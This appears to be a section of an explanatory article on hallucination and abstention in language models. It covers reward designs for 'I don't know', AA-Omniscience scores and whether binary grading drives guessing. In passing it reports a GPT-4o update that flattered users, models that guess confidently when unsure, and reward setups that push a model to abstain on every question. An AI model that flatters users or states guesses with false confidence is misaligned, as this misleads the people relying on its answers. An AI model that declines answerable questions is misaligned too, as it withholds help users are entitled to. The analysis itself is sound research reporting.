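This result is partly due to how these methods compare responses. A common method samples several responses to one question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. With a binary reward, wrong answers and abstentions both score 0, so an abstention can never score above average. If the model produces eight responses, six wrong and two abstaining, all eight score 0 and the model learns nothing from them. If the group also contains a right answer, the abstentions score below average and become rarer.

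Adding a reward for abstaining can cause the opposite problem. In the group of eight, suppose wrong answers score 0 and abstentions score 0.1. After the method divides by the spread of scores in the group, each abstention is about 1.7 standard deviations above average. A reward of 0.9 gives the same result, so a tiny reward can push the model towards abstaining as strongly as a large one. *KARL* reports that groups containing only wrong answers and abstentions dominate what the model learns about abstention. If the model eventually abstains every time, all the scores are equal and learning stops.

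*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) isolates the effect of the reward better than most studies because it changes only the reward for answering "I don't know". On multiple-choice medical questions, Granite-3.3-2B, a small IBM model, never abstained when this reward was −0.5 and always abstained when it was 0.3. At −0.25, it abstained on 7.0% of questions. Its wrong answers fell from 50.8% to 46.4%, but its right answers also fell, from 49.1% to 46.4%, so it was only slightly better than chance at choosing which questions to decline.

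Qwen-3-4B did better. At a value of 0.3, it abstained on 41.0% of questions, and its wrong answers fell from 32.5% to 10.3%. Its right answers also fell, from at most 67.5% to 48.7%. The same training didn't reduce hallucination on open-ended questions, because the model said "I don't know" too rarely at the start for the reward to reinforce it.

Later methods try to match the reward to the question. *To Answer or to Abstain* estimates p, the model's chance of answering a question correctly, and gives a reward of 1 − p for declining. If p is 30%, the reward is 0.7 for declining and averages 0.3 for answering, so declining has the higher expected reward whenever p is below 50%. The method also lowers the reward for declining when the model declines too often. *TIAR* (2026) reports that a 2025 study by Wei and others cut hallucination rates by 19.1% by using separate rewards for right answers,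 wrong answers and abstentions.

### Current rates

The evaluation firm Artificial Analysis runs a test called AA-Omniscience, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones and counts abstentions as zero. The penalty for a wrong answer is therefore 1, and answering raises the expected score only when the model's chance of being right is above 50%. The paper *AA-Omniscience* describes the original version as 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. The firm defines "hallucination rate" unusually, as the share of wrong answers among all responses that aren't correct, so it measures how often a model that can't answer correctly gives a wrong answer anyway.

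In November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, 54, on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which drops questions that had become too easy. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, but a net score of 46. The gap between accuracy and net score was wider for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on the older questions in April, when it led on accuracy with 57% but had a net score of only 20. The other figures in the table are calculated from the published scores and are approximate because of rounding.

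| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly answered | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (April) | 57% | 37% | 6% | 86% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (November) | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (November) | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% | 54 |

Claude Fable 5.1 has a hallucination rate of 69%, but only about a quarter of the answers it gives are wrong. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate in November, at 4%. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists other models released that month, such as GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, that could change this ranking.

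The highest net score on this test rose from 4.8 at its launch in November 2025 to 44 on the original questions by September 2026. Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that the lowest hallucination rate at launch was 28%, for Claude 4.5 Haiku.

Some newer models abstain less often than earlier ones. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 5 tends to answer more often when uncertain, which raised its hallucination rate to 50%. Anthropic says that its model Mythos 5.1 abstains less often on factual questions than Mythos 5, and that it gives more right answers and more wrong ones, for a slightly lower net score.

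Invented references seem to have declined more consistently. UA.News' *New AI models almost stop inventing academic references* describes an analysis, covered by *Nature* but not peer reviewed, in which the newest models almost never cited sources that don't exist. The change could come from better memory, searching, or abstaining more often, and retesting finished models can't show which.

### Does scoring explain the guessing?

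The proof about binary grading shows which response gets the best score, but it does not show how developers train their models. Kalai and colleagues say in their OpenAI post that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations. Their argument also requires that developers choose training methods and release models partly by test scores. They probably do, and the reward experiments show that such scoring suppresses abstention when developers use it in training. But those experiments used small open models, and nobody outside the companies can see how much binary scores influence a commercial chatbot.

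The current rates suggest that other choices matter too. Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.1 compete on the same public tests, yet one declines to answer far more often than the other. Developers also penalize wrong answers in their own tests. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, gives right answers minus wrong ones as the key score. By September 2026, AA-Omniscience was also one of ten tests in the index that Artificial Analysis uses to rank models overall. So binary tests probably encourage guessing without determining how much a model guesses.

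Users' preferences may be another cause. Someone who asks for a birthday and can't check it may rate a confident date above "I don't know", and training on such ratings would reward guesses. The evidence is indirect. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that flattered users, explaining that it had given too much weight to immediate feedback such as thumbs-up ratings (Infobae, *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores*, 2026). This shows that ratings can distort a model's answers, but the distortion was flattery rather than guesses about facts.

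Reducing flattery doesn't necessarily reduce errors. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-6 Luna, the model in the free version of ChatGPT, to give shorter and less flattering answers. The new version made more factual errors than the previous one on all six of OpenAI's measures, though fewer than the August model. Several things changed at once, so the comparison doesn't show which change raised the error rate.

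A guess can be useful if the user knows that it is one. The fact-checking organisation Full Fact asked five chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks in 2026. TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu* reports that the answers were generally right, but that Full Fact's chief executive, Chris Morris, thought the main problem was their tone, which was equally confident whether an answer was right or out of date. A model could serve users who want an answer by giving its best guess and marking it as uncertain, but binary grading gives no credit for the warning.

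Abstaining reduces coverage, the number of questions a model answers correctly. A low hallucination rate is easy to reach if coverage doesn't matter. In September 2026, MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, had the lowest hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience, at 1%. The most accurate model was not among the three with the lowest rates.

How many questions a model should leave unanswered depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. In the table, Claude Fable 5.1 gives about 9 more right answers per 100 questions than Gemini 4 Carbon, and about 17 more wrong ones. If a right answer earns 1 point, the two models are equally useful when a wrong answer loses about 0.54 points. Someone who checks every answer before using it may lose less than that from a wrong one, and would then do better with Claude Fable 5.1. The penalty is far larger for a drug dose that nobody will check.
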